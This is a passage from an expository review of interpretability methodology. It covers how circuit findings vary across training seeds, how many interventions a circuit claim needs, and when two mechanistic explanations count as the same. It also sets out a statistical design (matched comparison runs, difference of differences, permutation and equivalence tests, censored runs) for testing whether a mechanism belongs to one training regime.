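The circuit is the same size in all five seeds at a threshold of 0.9, but two seeds need an extra head at 0.95. The success rates are more informative than the sizes because they show that the best pair of heads works well in all five models, though slightly better in some than in others.

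Circuit size can also change during training. The researchers examined the seed-21 model at five checkpoints in the second half of its run, when its accuracy stayed between 98.5% and 99.2%. The success rates of the best pair of heads at each checkpoint were, in order, 0.958, 0.937, 0.944, 0.940 and 0.963. With τ = 0.95, the circuit therefore had two heads at the first and last checkpoints and three at the others. With τ = 0.9, two heads would have been enough at all five. At the earlier checkpoints, the researchers searched only the 14 heads with the largest effects in the finished model, so they may have missed better pairs.

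The difference between GPT-2 small and the other five models is much larger. Its best pair succeeds 47% of the time, while the best pairs in the five seeds average 94%, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. The three heads in GPT-2 small are in layers 7 and 8, counting from 0, while the best pair in each of the other five models has one head in layer 8 and one in layer 9 or 10.

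Variation between seeds of the second recipe is unlikely to explain such a large gap. However, we have only one network from OpenAI's recipe, so we don't know how much its results vary between runs. We also can't tell from this comparison which part of the recipe matters. One known difference is that the five seed models scale down their attention scores more in later layers.

### How many interventions a claim needs

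Researchers can rarely test every input, so they usually estimate success rates from a sample. They commonly test all the candidate sets on the same prompts and report a circuit if any set clears the threshold. With hundreds of candidates, one may clear it by luck. When He, Wu and colleagues used this method on claims that were false by half a percentage point, they accepted them 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000.

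They also worked out how many interventions a reliable test needs. The answer depends on the information distance D*, which measures how hard it is to distinguish the real network from the most similar one for which the claim is false:

D* = max over w of min over θ′ of Σ_a w_a · KL(P_θ^a ‖ P_θ′^a)

Here θ is the network's actual mechanism, and θ′ is any mechanism for which the claim is false. The researchers assign a share w_a of their interventions to each type a. KL is the divergence between the results the two mechanisms would give.

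On average, each intervention adds D* to the logarithm of the odds in favour of the real mechanism over its closest rival. To keep the chance of a false claim below α, the odds have to reach 1/α, so the expected number of interventions is at least

log(1/α) / D*

For α = 0.05, the numerator is about 3.0. If D* = 0.01, a test needs at least 300 interventions on average.

One of the recurrent networks is close to this example. The threshold was 0.9 and the best set had a success rate of 0.94, which gives

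D* = 0.94·ln(0.94/0.90) + 0.06·ln(0.06/0.10) ≈ 0.0102

The minimum is then 293 interventions. The test that He, Wu and colleagues developed needed a median of about 1,280, and both numbers rise steeply as the success rate approaches the threshold:

| Success rate of the best set | Minimum | Median in practice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.940 | 293 | 1,280 |
| 0.920 | 1,260 | 5,810 |
| 0.910 | 5,230 | 22,500 |
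| 0.905 | 21,200 | 83,700 |

Halving the distance to the threshold roughly quadruples the number of interventions needed to confirm a claim, which can make similar networks look different. Confirming that two heads are enough at τ = 0.9 took a median of 391 interventions for seed 81 and 72,728 for seed 343. A researcher limited to 10,000 interventions would usually confirm the claim for the first model but not the second, although it is true of both.

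When D* is zero, no number of trials is enough. He, Wu and colleagues built two small networks with identical outputs, one with feedback connections and one without. Experiments that only set the input and read the output cannot distinguish them, but recording a single internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

The method also works on larger models. The researchers predicted the resources needed to test each of 223 claims about circuits in seven chat models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, then ran the tests. They confirmed 220 of the claims, and the resources used were within the predicted range for 89% of those. The three unconfirmed claims all had a threshold of 0.98 and success rates of about 0.981.

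Showing that a mechanism is absent takes more work than showing that it is present, which matters for claims that a mechanism is specific to one training regime. Researchers need only one example to show that a circuit of a certain size exists, but they have to rule out every smaller set to show that no smaller circuit does. In the chat models, confirming that a small set of heads was enough at τ = 0.9 took between 100 and about 14,000 interventions, while ruling out every pair took between 110,000 and 330,000. Even then, the result excludes only pairs of whole heads at the last word, so a mechanism spread over more components could still be there.

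### One network is one observation

The error rate α in these tests applies to a claim about a single network. That network is only one observation of its training regime, no matter how many interventions a researcher runs on it.

He, Wu and colleagues confirmed that recalling a country's capital takes exactly two attention heads in a chat model with 1.5 billion parameters and exactly three in each of the versions with 0.5 billion and 3 billion. These results are reliable for the three models, but with only one model of each size, we can't tell whether the difference comes from size, some other difference in training, or chance.

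The differences between models in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) are large but hard to interpret without other seeds. The study compared Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which each use about 1 billion parameters per token but differ in training data, architecture or both. On indirect-object identification, disabling heads that attend to the previous word lowered Pythia's accuracy by 82 percentage points but raised OLMo's by 6 and OLMoE's by 26. OLMo depended most on heads that attend to the repeated name, and OLMoE on heads that attend to the correct name.

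Xu compared these effects with those of disabling ten random sets of heads from the same layers. This comparison is a good check that the chosen heads matter within a model, but it doesn't show how much two runs of the same recipe would differ. The five GPT-2 seeds had similar pairs of heads, so the type of head may rarely change completely between seeds. But those models are much smaller, and nobody in either study trained a second Pythia 1B.

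Whether a head looks important also depends on the measure. Disabling the repeated-name heads in OLMoE barely changed how often its top prediction was correct, but it cut the average margin between the two names' scores from 3.95 to 0.95. Results may depend on details of the prompts as well. GPT-2 small preferred the right name in 99.6% of He, Wu and colleagues' prompts but only 57% of Xu's, although the two sets of prompts have nearly the same wording.

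### Different connections, same computation

Even if a difference between two regimes is clearly larger than the differences between seeds, the circuits may still carry out the same computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found a consistent difference of this kind within single networks.

They studied a copying task in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The model reads a sequence such as A B C D … A B C and should continue with D. They kept the task the same but varied how common the words were in the models' pretraining data, using four frequency bands and a mixture of all four. They extracted three circuits per condition in each model, or 75 in total. Their extraction method, ACDC, starts with all the connections between a model's components and removes those that affect its output by less than a threshold.

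The models appeared to process common and rare words in the same way, even though the circuits for different bands contained different connections and those for rare words were consistently larger. Connections found only in one band's circuit usually also helped with words from the other bands. The connections that most bands shared were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model above 70 million parameters. Interchange interventions confirmed that the representations of common and rare words were interchangeable.

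Repeated extractions within one band also gave different connections. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest that a model has several routes for the same information and that small differences in the examples determine which routes the method keeps. Moving the threshold one step up or down changed circuit size by a factor of two to three, but changed how well the circuits transferred between bands by at most 5.5 percentage points.

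The researchers used a positive control to check that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to follow two rules, one that required copying from the prompt and one that required recalling a memorised answer. Ablations confirmed that the rules relied on different components, and the tests found differences in both structure and function. The main experiment could still have missed small effects, because it could reliably detect only advantages of at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. It also didn't test for specialisation within a component or at particular positions in the text.

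These experiments varied the input, not the seed. Testing whether circuits transfer is harder between separately trained networks, because a given head in one network has no particular counterpart in the other. Fine-tuned copies of one model are an exception, since their heads start out the same. Rojas Nunez and colleagues, who compared circuits after supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, could therefore test whether each model's circuit also works in the other. They could also extract the circuit from one model several times to see how much overlap to expect when nothing has changed.

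### When two explanations count as the same

For separately trained networks, researchers need another way to decide whether two mechanisms match. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes that two explanations are equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. By this rule, the first section's two ways of adding three numbers are different explanations, because a network can fit one without fitting the other.

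It is impossible to list every network that fits an explanation, so Sun and Toneva developed a method called Congruity that estimates equivalence from samples. Researchers don't need to know either network's algorithm to use it:

1. Create variants of each network by changing components that don't affect the behaviour.
2. Record the internal representations of these networks and measure how well a linear transformation can turn one network's representations into another's.
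3. Check whether each network is closer to its own variant or to the other network. Do this once in each direction for n rounds, and let s be the number of times its own variant is closer.
4. Calculate the score 1 − |s/n − 1|.

If the networks use the same algorithm, each network's own variant should be closer about half the time. 100 rounds give 200 comparisons, so s is about 100 and the score is close to 1. If each network's own variant is always closer, s is 200 and the score is 0.

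Sun and Toneva first tested the method on networks with known algorithms. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, and produced 100 transformers for each. Networks with the same algorithm had high scores. Scores averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. The method can therefore detect partial similarity, which could help with cases such as the Clock and the Pizza, where two networks may count as using the same algorithm or different ones depending on how abstractly we describe them.

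They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on indirect-object identification. Earlier work had found one circuit in the GPT-2 models and another in the Pythia models. The average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. This agrees with the earlier work, but the families also differ in training data and tokenizer, which could make their representations less similar even if the algorithm were the same. Applying the method to the five GPT-2 models that differ only in seed would show how much variation to expect within one recipe.

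In the theory behind the method, Sun and Toneva prove that similar representations imply similar explanations only if the explanations are specific enough. Every accurate network fits the explanation "it computes the right answer", so showing that two networks share it would mean very little.

### When one network fits several algorithms

A single network may also have more than one valid explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it could check separately for "only the first" and "only the second".

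The researchers tested two candidate algorithms with interchange interventions, and each fit the same network perfectly at several locations. They also found many smaller circuits in the network that computed XOR on their own, and most circuits had more than one consistent interpretation.

Suppose one group finds one algorithm in a network from regime A, and another group finds a different algorithm in a network from regime B. Both findings could be correct even if the two networks were identical, because each network could contain both algorithms. To show a difference, researchers have to test for both algorithms in both networks.

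The problem is worse if researchers can use a very flexible method to search for an algorithm's variables. Newer methods transform a layer's activations with a function called an alignment map, swap part of the result, and transform it back, rather than swapping the activations of chosen neurons directly. This helps when a variable is spread over many neurons. The map is usually linear, but the theory doesn't require it to be.

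Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that an unrestricted map can match any network to any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions, one of which is that different inputs produce different activations. A flexible enough map can then work like a lookup table that converts each activation into whatever value the algorithm requires. In one experiment, such maps reached 100% accuracy on interchange interventions for indirect-object identification in language models with random weights. Those models had learned nothing, so the maps must have supplied the structure that the test appeared to find.

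One reply is to allow only linear maps, for which the proof doesn't hold. But there is evidence that networks store some information nonlinearly, which a linear map could miss. Sutter and colleagues describe this as a dilemma, because without the restriction there is no principled way to decide how much complexity to accept in exchange for a better fit.

Researchers comparing two regimes can avoid part of this dilemma by applying the same kinds of map to both networks and to a network with random weights. Sutter and colleagues found that as language models trained, simpler maps were enough for a perfect match. Plotting accuracy against map complexity could therefore show whether an algorithm fits a trained network more easily than an untrained one, and one regime more easily than the other.

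Researchers can also swap whole heads or neurons, as He, Wu and colleagues did. This requires no fitted map, so the lookup-table problem doesn't arise. But these swaps show which components carry a variable, and several algorithms may use the same variable. Méloux and colleagues also found several perfect matches when they searched groups of individual neurons, so avoiding flexible maps does not guarantee a unique explanation.

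Méloux and colleagues discuss whether explanations need to be unique. A researcher could accept any explanation that predicts a network's behaviour or lets people control it. Those who want a unique explanation could use stricter criteria or require it to pass several kinds of test. Sun and Toneva compare all the networks that fit each explanation, which avoids choosing a single explanation. Their definition still depends on which maps researchers allow, and they treat Sutter and colleagues' result as the extreme case in which every map is allowed.

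Testing whether a mechanism is regime-specific may not require a unique explanation. Suppose an algorithm predicts the effects of interventions in many seeds from one regime but consistently fails in seeds from the other, using the same restricted maps and equally accurate networks. The regimes then probably produce different mechanisms, even if a second algorithm also fits the first group. Success in both groups is weaker evidence that they share a mechanism, because other algorithms might also fit both, and one of those might separate the groups under a more detailed test.

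## A design for testing whether a mechanism belongs to one regime

The research group in the first section trained a model with a new objective, found four important attention heads and attributed them to the objective. To test that claim, the group has to train other models with the standard objective and decide when in training to compare them with its own. It needs more than one comparison because each fails to rule out a different explanation.

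### Four comparison runs

| Comparison run | What can no longer explain a difference | What still could |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training for equal steps | The amount of training | Slower progress under standard training |
| Standard training to equal test accuracy | One network has learned the task and the other has not | Changes that come after the task is learned |
| Standard training until nothing changes | Slower progress | Any other feature of the new regime, such as extra data |
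| Sham training | Extra steps or extra data of any kind | Side effects that the sham did not copy |

The equal-steps run shows what the new regime adds for a given amount of training, but it can't distinguish a missing mechanism from a late one. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* describes two multilayer perceptrons with different activation functions. Both learned modular addition and ended with about 75% of the energy in their embeddings at five Fourier frequencies. One generalised about 26,000 steps after fitting its training data, and the other took 80,000. A comparison at step 50,000 would have shown that only one had generalised.

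To run standard training until nothing changes, the group needs a rule for when to stop. Test accuracy is a poor guide, since Truong's networks kept changing for at least 10,000 steps after they generalised. The group could instead track the quantity it wants to compare, such as the accuracy lost when it ablates the four heads, and stop once that quantity has stayed within a narrow range for half of the run. It should choose the rule before seeing any results. Even then, the quantity might change again with more training, so the claim holds only up to the length of the run.

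Sham training takes its name from medicine, where a sham treatment copies a procedure but omits the part that is supposed to work. For a fine-tuned language model, it is the extra training on ordinary text suggested earlier, with the same number of updates, learning rate and batch size as the original run. For reinforcement learning, the researcher could give rewards at random but as often as in the original run, so that the model still trains on its own attempts.

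*Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (Ootani, 2026) used a similar control. The task was to calculate (a·b + c·d) modulo 10. A single small transformer trained on 160 problems did not generalise in any of ten attempts. A pipeline of two networks, one trained on 80 multiplications and the other on 80 additions, succeeded in all ten at the higher of two weight decays. But the pipeline also learned from the intermediate answers, which the single network was not given. Ootani therefore trained another single network to write out those intermediate answers for the same 160 problems, and it also failed in all ten attempts.

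The extra supervision was therefore not enough. Ootani attributes the pipeline's success to coverage, because 80 examples are 80% of all possible sums of two digits, while 160 are only 1.6% of the full problems. This is plausible, but the pipeline also had two networks and a built-in division of labour that the control lacked.

### Why the runs cannot match on everything

Choosing a checkpoint fixes its training loss and test accuracy. Two runs can therefore match on steps, loss and accuracy only by coincidence, which is unlikely if one regime learns much faster than the other.

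Hampton, Khan and Khan (2026), in *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking*, compared an ordinary transformer with one designed to learn addition modulo 113 quickly. The fast version keeps its internal states at a fixed length and starts with sines and cosines in its embedding table. With one layer, it reached 95% test accuracy after 768 epochs on average. Only 8 of 25 ordinary networks did so within 50,000 epochs, and those took 37,350 on average. Matching on accuracy therefore means comparing networks whose training times differ by a factor of almost fifty. If the networks are instead matched at 50,000 epochs, the fast ones average 100% test accuracy and the ordinary ones 45%.

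Matching on training loss has a similar problem, because the loss can be equally low during a grokking plateau and after it. The researcher has to report several imperfect matches and check whether the difference appears in all of them. If it appears at equal steps but disappears at equal accuracy, the regimes probably differ in how fast they learn.

### A difference of differences

To separate speed from mechanism, we need measurements from both regimes at two stages of training. Let E(r, s) be the test accuracy that a network trained under regime r loses when a researcher ablates the mechanism at stage s. The gap between the regimes at that stage is

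G(s) = E(new, s) − E(standard, s)

and the difference of differences is

D = G(early) − G(late)

D is the part of the early gap that closes with more training, and G(late) is the part that remains.

In an invented example, ablating the four heads at 50,000 steps reduces performance by 0.70 under the new objective and by 0.15 under the standard one. At 200,000 steps, the reduction is 0.68 under the standard objective, and we assume it is still 0.70 under the new one.

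| | 50,000 steps | 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| New objective | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Standard objective | 0.15 | 0.68 |
| Gap | 0.55 | 0.02 |

D is 0.55 − 0.02 = 0.53, so almost all of the early gap closes. The new objective seems to have made the mechanism appear sooner, and the group should not call it regime-specific.

If the last figure were 0.15 instead of 0.68, the gap would be 0.55 at both stages and D would be 0. Four times as much training would not have changed the gap, which is what we would expect if the objective were responsible. We have to report the late gap along with D, because D would also be 0 if the two regimes had never differed.

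The second version supports the group's claim only if the standard network has learned the task, because ablation can't remove more accuracy than the network has. If the standard network is right 16% of the time and guessing gives 1%, then 0.15 is the largest possible loss, and the four heads may account for all of its above-chance accuracy. If it is right 98% of the time, the same loss means that it can still mostly do the task without those heads. It might still have the mechanism in other heads, or a second copy of it, so the group would also need interchange interventions.

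Researchers should calculate D for each seed and test it directly. A common mistake is to test each group separately and infer a difference because only one result is statistically significant, for example because ablation has a significant effect under the new regime but not under the standard one. *Banishing “Black/White Thinking”*, an article on teaching statistics, gives an invented example with two drugs that help mice stay on a rotating rod. Drug A adds 25 seconds with a standard error of 10 (p = 0.012), and drug B adds 10 seconds with the same standard error (p = 0.32). The difference is 15 seconds, but its standard error is √(10² + 10²) ≈ 14, so p is about 0.29 and the data don't show that A is better. *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences* found that only 29% of the relevant analyses tested whether a treatment's effect differed between the sexes.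 Most of the others compared the conclusions of separate tests for each sex.

Economists use a similar calculation, called difference-in-differences, when they can't run an experiment. It assumes parallel trends, which the textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) describes as the treated group following the same path as the control group if it had not received the treatment. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to language models to estimate how much training on a batch of text improves a model's predictions of that text. Retraining without each batch would have taken too much compute, so the paper subtracts the improvement on held-out text from the improvement on the batch over the same period.

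Using the method in place of a long standard run would be risky, because the early trend of a network that groks is a poor predictor of where it will end up. In the design described here, researchers train both regimes to both stages, so they don't have to assume how a long standard run would turn out.

### Tuning each arm

A regime can also look slow because its settings are poor. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* compared an MLP with a transformer on addition modulo 97. Architecture is not part of the training regime as defined here, but the problem is the same. The two were trained with different optimisers, and the result changed twice as the settings changed. The table gives the delay between fitting the training data and generalising, with standard deviations over five seeds:

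| Settings | MLP | Transformer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early runs, transformer poorly tuned | – | – | 2.18 |
| Usual settings for each | 45,600 ± 5,550 | 50,800 ± 22,565 | 1.11 |
| Weight decay tuned for each | 26,800 ± 6,419 | 50,800 ± 38,745 | 1.90 |

The abstract reports the ratio of 1.11 and concludes that the gap largely disappears, while the main text treats 1.90 as definitive and attributes the change to the transformer's weight decay having been too low. But the transformer's average delay is the same in both rows, so the whole change comes from the MLP, which became faster when its weight decay doubled.

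The explanation seems to rest on a smaller set of runs used to choose the settings. With three seeds, the transformer's average delay was 24,000 steps at a weight decay of 5 and 44,000 at a weight decay of 1, but this advantage disappeared with five seeds. The best of six noisy averages is often best partly by luck, so researchers need fresh seeds to measure how well the chosen setting performs. A weight decay of 5 was also the highest they tried, so the best value may be higher.

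Poor settings can reverse a comparison. With one combination of width, learning rate and weight decay, MLPs generalised in two of five runs with the ReLU activation function and in none of five with GELU. With another combination, all ten runs generalised, and the GELU networks did so more than four times as fast as the ReLU networks.

Each arm should get the same tuning budget. Researchers should tune on a measure other than the mechanism, such as validation loss, because otherwise they could select the settings that produce the difference they hope to find.

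### How many seeds

If the two regimes have the same effect, the labels "new" and "standard" are arbitrary, and every way of assigning them to the finished runs is equally likely. A permutation test counts how many of these assignments give a difference at least as large as the observed one.

With three runs per regime there are 20 assignments. The clearest possible result is that every run under one regime has a higher ablation cost than every run under the other. Two assignments are that extreme, the real one and its mirror image, so the two-sided p-value can't be below 2/20 = 0.10. In general, with n runs per regime, the minimum is 2 divided by the number of ways to choose n runs from 2n:

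| Runs per regime | Assignments | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 |

Pairing runs by seed gives both members of a pair the same initial weights and data order, which removes some of the noise. The permutation test then swaps labels only within each pair, so n pairs allow only 2ⁿ assignments. Five pairs can't give a two-sided p-value below 0.063, but six can reach 0.031.

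Checkpoints don't count as additional runs. Truong and colleagues report a combined p-value below 10⁻¹⁶⁸ for the correlation between entropy and Fourier structure, calculated from 1,313 checkpoints. But these came from five seeds, and neighbouring checkpoints of one run are almost identical. The correlation is negative in all five seeds, so a sign test that treats each seed as one observation gives p = 0.063. The pattern may well be real, but the evidence is much weaker than the combined p-value suggests.

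The number of seeds a study needs depends on how much its runs vary. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) trained ten configurations five times each, and the standard deviation of the time to generalise was typically 8% of the mean. It was 18% for a configuration that only just generalised within its budget. In the architecture study, the standard deviation of the transformer's delay was 44% of the mean at the usual settings.

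Averaging over seeds can also hide distinct groups of runs. Biderman and colleagues point out that it treats the differences between seeds as noise. An average ablation effect of 0.35 could mean that every network depends partly on the mechanism, or that half depend on it heavily and the rest not at all. Plotting each seed separately would show which is the case.

Training runs with the same seed can still have different outcomes. Ootani trained 300 networks twice, changing only the number of processor threads, which affects the order in which the computer adds numbers and therefore the rounding errors. Forty-nine networks generalised in only one of the two runs, though the total that generalised hardly changed, from 74 to 81. Both arms should therefore run on the same hardware with the same settings, and a difference between two individual runs is weak evidence of a difference between the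 regimes.

### Showing that two regimes do not differ

If the group finds no significant gap at 200,000 steps, it can't yet conclude that the regimes lead to the same mechanism, because a small or noisy experiment could miss a real difference. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends first choosing the smallest difference that would matter, then testing whether anything larger can be ruled out. The usual procedure sets an upper and a lower bound, then tests separately whether the true difference could be above the upper bound or below the lower one. If the group can reject both possibilities at the 5% level, it can treat the regimes as equivalent for practical purposes. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between the bounds.

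*Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) uses an example about muscles to show how to choose the bounds. A drug halves a muscle's force, and one possible cause is that the muscle becomes more acidic. Earlier work suggests that halving the force this way would take a change of about 0.3 pH units. If the measured change is reliably within ±0.1, acidity alone can't explain the loss of force. Similarly, the group set out to explain a gap of 0.55 in ablation cost, so it might treat a late gap within ±0.10 as negligible.

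Suppose the late gap is 0.02 and the standard deviation between seeds is 0.08 in each regime. With five seeds each, the 90% interval runs from about −0.07 to 0.11, which is too wide for the group to claim equivalence. With ten seeds each, it runs from −0.04 to 0.08, which is narrow enough. Showing that a gap is absent takes more runs than detecting a large one, and five seeds would easily have been enough to detect a gap of 0.55.

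The claim that MLPs and transformers hardly differ at their usual settings would fail this test, because the 90% interval for the difference in delay runs from about −16,000 to +27,000 steps and the delays themselves are about 50,000 steps. Ootani's comparison of thread counts does better because it used 300 pairs. Its 95% interval for the change in success rate runs from −2.2 to +6.9 percentage points, where positive values favour more threads. This rules out a change of 10 points but not one of 5.

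### Runs that never generalise

Some runs reach the end of the training budget without generalising. We know only that they need longer than the budget, if they would generalise at all. Statisticians call such observations censored and analyse them with survival analysis, which was developed for studies that end while some patients are still alive.

One simple measure is the restricted mean. Every run that fails counts as if it had generalised at the end of the budget L:

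restricted mean = average of min(T, L) over all runs

where T is the time a run takes to generalise. For the ordinary one-layer networks that Hampton and colleagues trained, the mean over the eight successes is 37,350 epochs, while the restricted mean over all 25 runs is 45,952. This is still an underestimate of the true average, and it depends on L, so both regimes need the same budget.

Leaving out the failures can reverse a result. In the architecture study, the average delay was 72,000 steps for the four of five two-layer MLPs that succeeded and 33,333 for the three of five eight-layer ones, which makes the deeper networks look about twice as fast. If time is counted from the start of training and each failure is assigned the full budget of 400,000 steps, the restricted mean is about 139,000 steps for the shallow networks and 181,000 for the deep ones. Five runs at each depth are too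 few to tell which is faster.

Plotting the share of runs that have not yet generalised at each point in training can distinguish two regimes with the same restricted mean, such as one that is slow but reliable and one that is fast but often fails. Researchers should also decide in advance how to handle unresolved runs. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) fixed the model sizes, number of seeds and censoring rules before collecting its last set of 190 runs, and reported the three unresolved runs separately.

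The same problem affects comparisons of circuits. If all 25 networks generalise under one regime and only 8 of 25 under the other, a researcher who examines only the successes compares every network from the first regime with the quickest third from the second, whose circuits may not be typical of that regime. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* was even more selective on its second task, where only 24 of 508 runs met its criteria. Researchers should also examine the failed networks and, where practical, train them for longer.

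### Conditions for a causal result

Ablations and interchange interventions can distinguish two regimes only if both arms get equal search effort and the same intervention and metric. The effect also has to be larger than the variation between seeds and persist when the arms are compared at matched stages. Finally, the study has to include a manipulation during training that adds or removes the mechanism.

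A mechanism can seem to belong to one regime because researchers searched harder for it there. Suppose each candidate set of heads has a 1% chance of passing a test by luck. If the sets are independent, a researcher who tries 200 in the new networks has an 87% chance of at least one false success, compared with 10% for ten sets in the standard networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain-imaging study that found apparent responses to photographs in a dead fish, reviews many cases in which interpretability methods produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. It recommends applying the same method to baseline networks, such as randomised ones or partly trained checkpoints.

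Testing the standard networks only at the four head positions found in the new ones is also unfair, because the mechanism may be elsewhere in the standard networks. The group should search each arm from scratch with the same method, then confirm the result in new seeds. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) tested a measure of timing on new seeds, defining it on 15 and only then training another 15 for the test.

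The same intervention can disturb one network more than another. Setting a head to zero, for example, is a larger change in a network where that head has large outputs. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) shows how much of an effect can come from the disturbance itself. Erasing a direction computed from shuffled labels had 61–76% of the effect of erasing the direction being studied, and the two changes were about the same size. In the paper's interchange experiments, the control changes were less than half as large as the main one, so their tiny effects prove little. A comparison of regimes therefore needs a control of matching size in each network, and it should measure how far the main effect exceeds the control's.

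If the effect is no larger than the variation between seeds, it may come from drawing two different networks from the same distribution. Two networks drawn at random from the recurrent networks in the previous section would differ in circuit size about half the time.

A difference between regimes that disappears when networks are compared at matched stages may be one of timing, as with the high-norm networks that seemed to fail but only needed longer training. Networks can also lose accuracy after they generalise. All 50 of Hampton and colleagues' two-layer networks reached 95% test accuracy at some point, but 22 of the 25 ordinary networks and 7 of the 25 fast ones later fell below it at least once. Although fewer fast networks fell back, slightly fewer were above 95% at epoch 50,000 (20, compared with 23 ordinary ones). A researcher who analysed each network's circuit when it first reached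 95% could therefore be describing a solution that some of the networks were about to lose.

Finally, the researcher has to change the regime during training and see whether the mechanism changes too. Two sets of networks trained separately may differ in several ways, so a reliable difference between them doesn't show what caused it. The researcher could instead branch a single run, switching one copy to the new objective and leaving the other alone. If the objective creates the mechanism, the mechanism should appear only in the switched copy. Removing the objective is a weaker test if the mechanism stays, because a circuit can outlast the conditions that produced it, as the slow half of the crossover between learning rules showed.

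When a regime has several components, the researcher also has to vary them separately. Hampton and colleagues trained ten networks for each of the 16 combinations of four settings, including weight decay and the step that fixes the length of the internal states. With weight decay, fixing the length made networks generalise 8 to 37 times as fast. But none of the 20 networks with a fixed length and neither weight decay nor normalised output weights generalised within the training budget. In several combinations without a fixed length, all ten networks generalised. Fixing the length also changes the scale of the network's outputs, so even this experiment can't show whether the geometry or the scale caused these effects.
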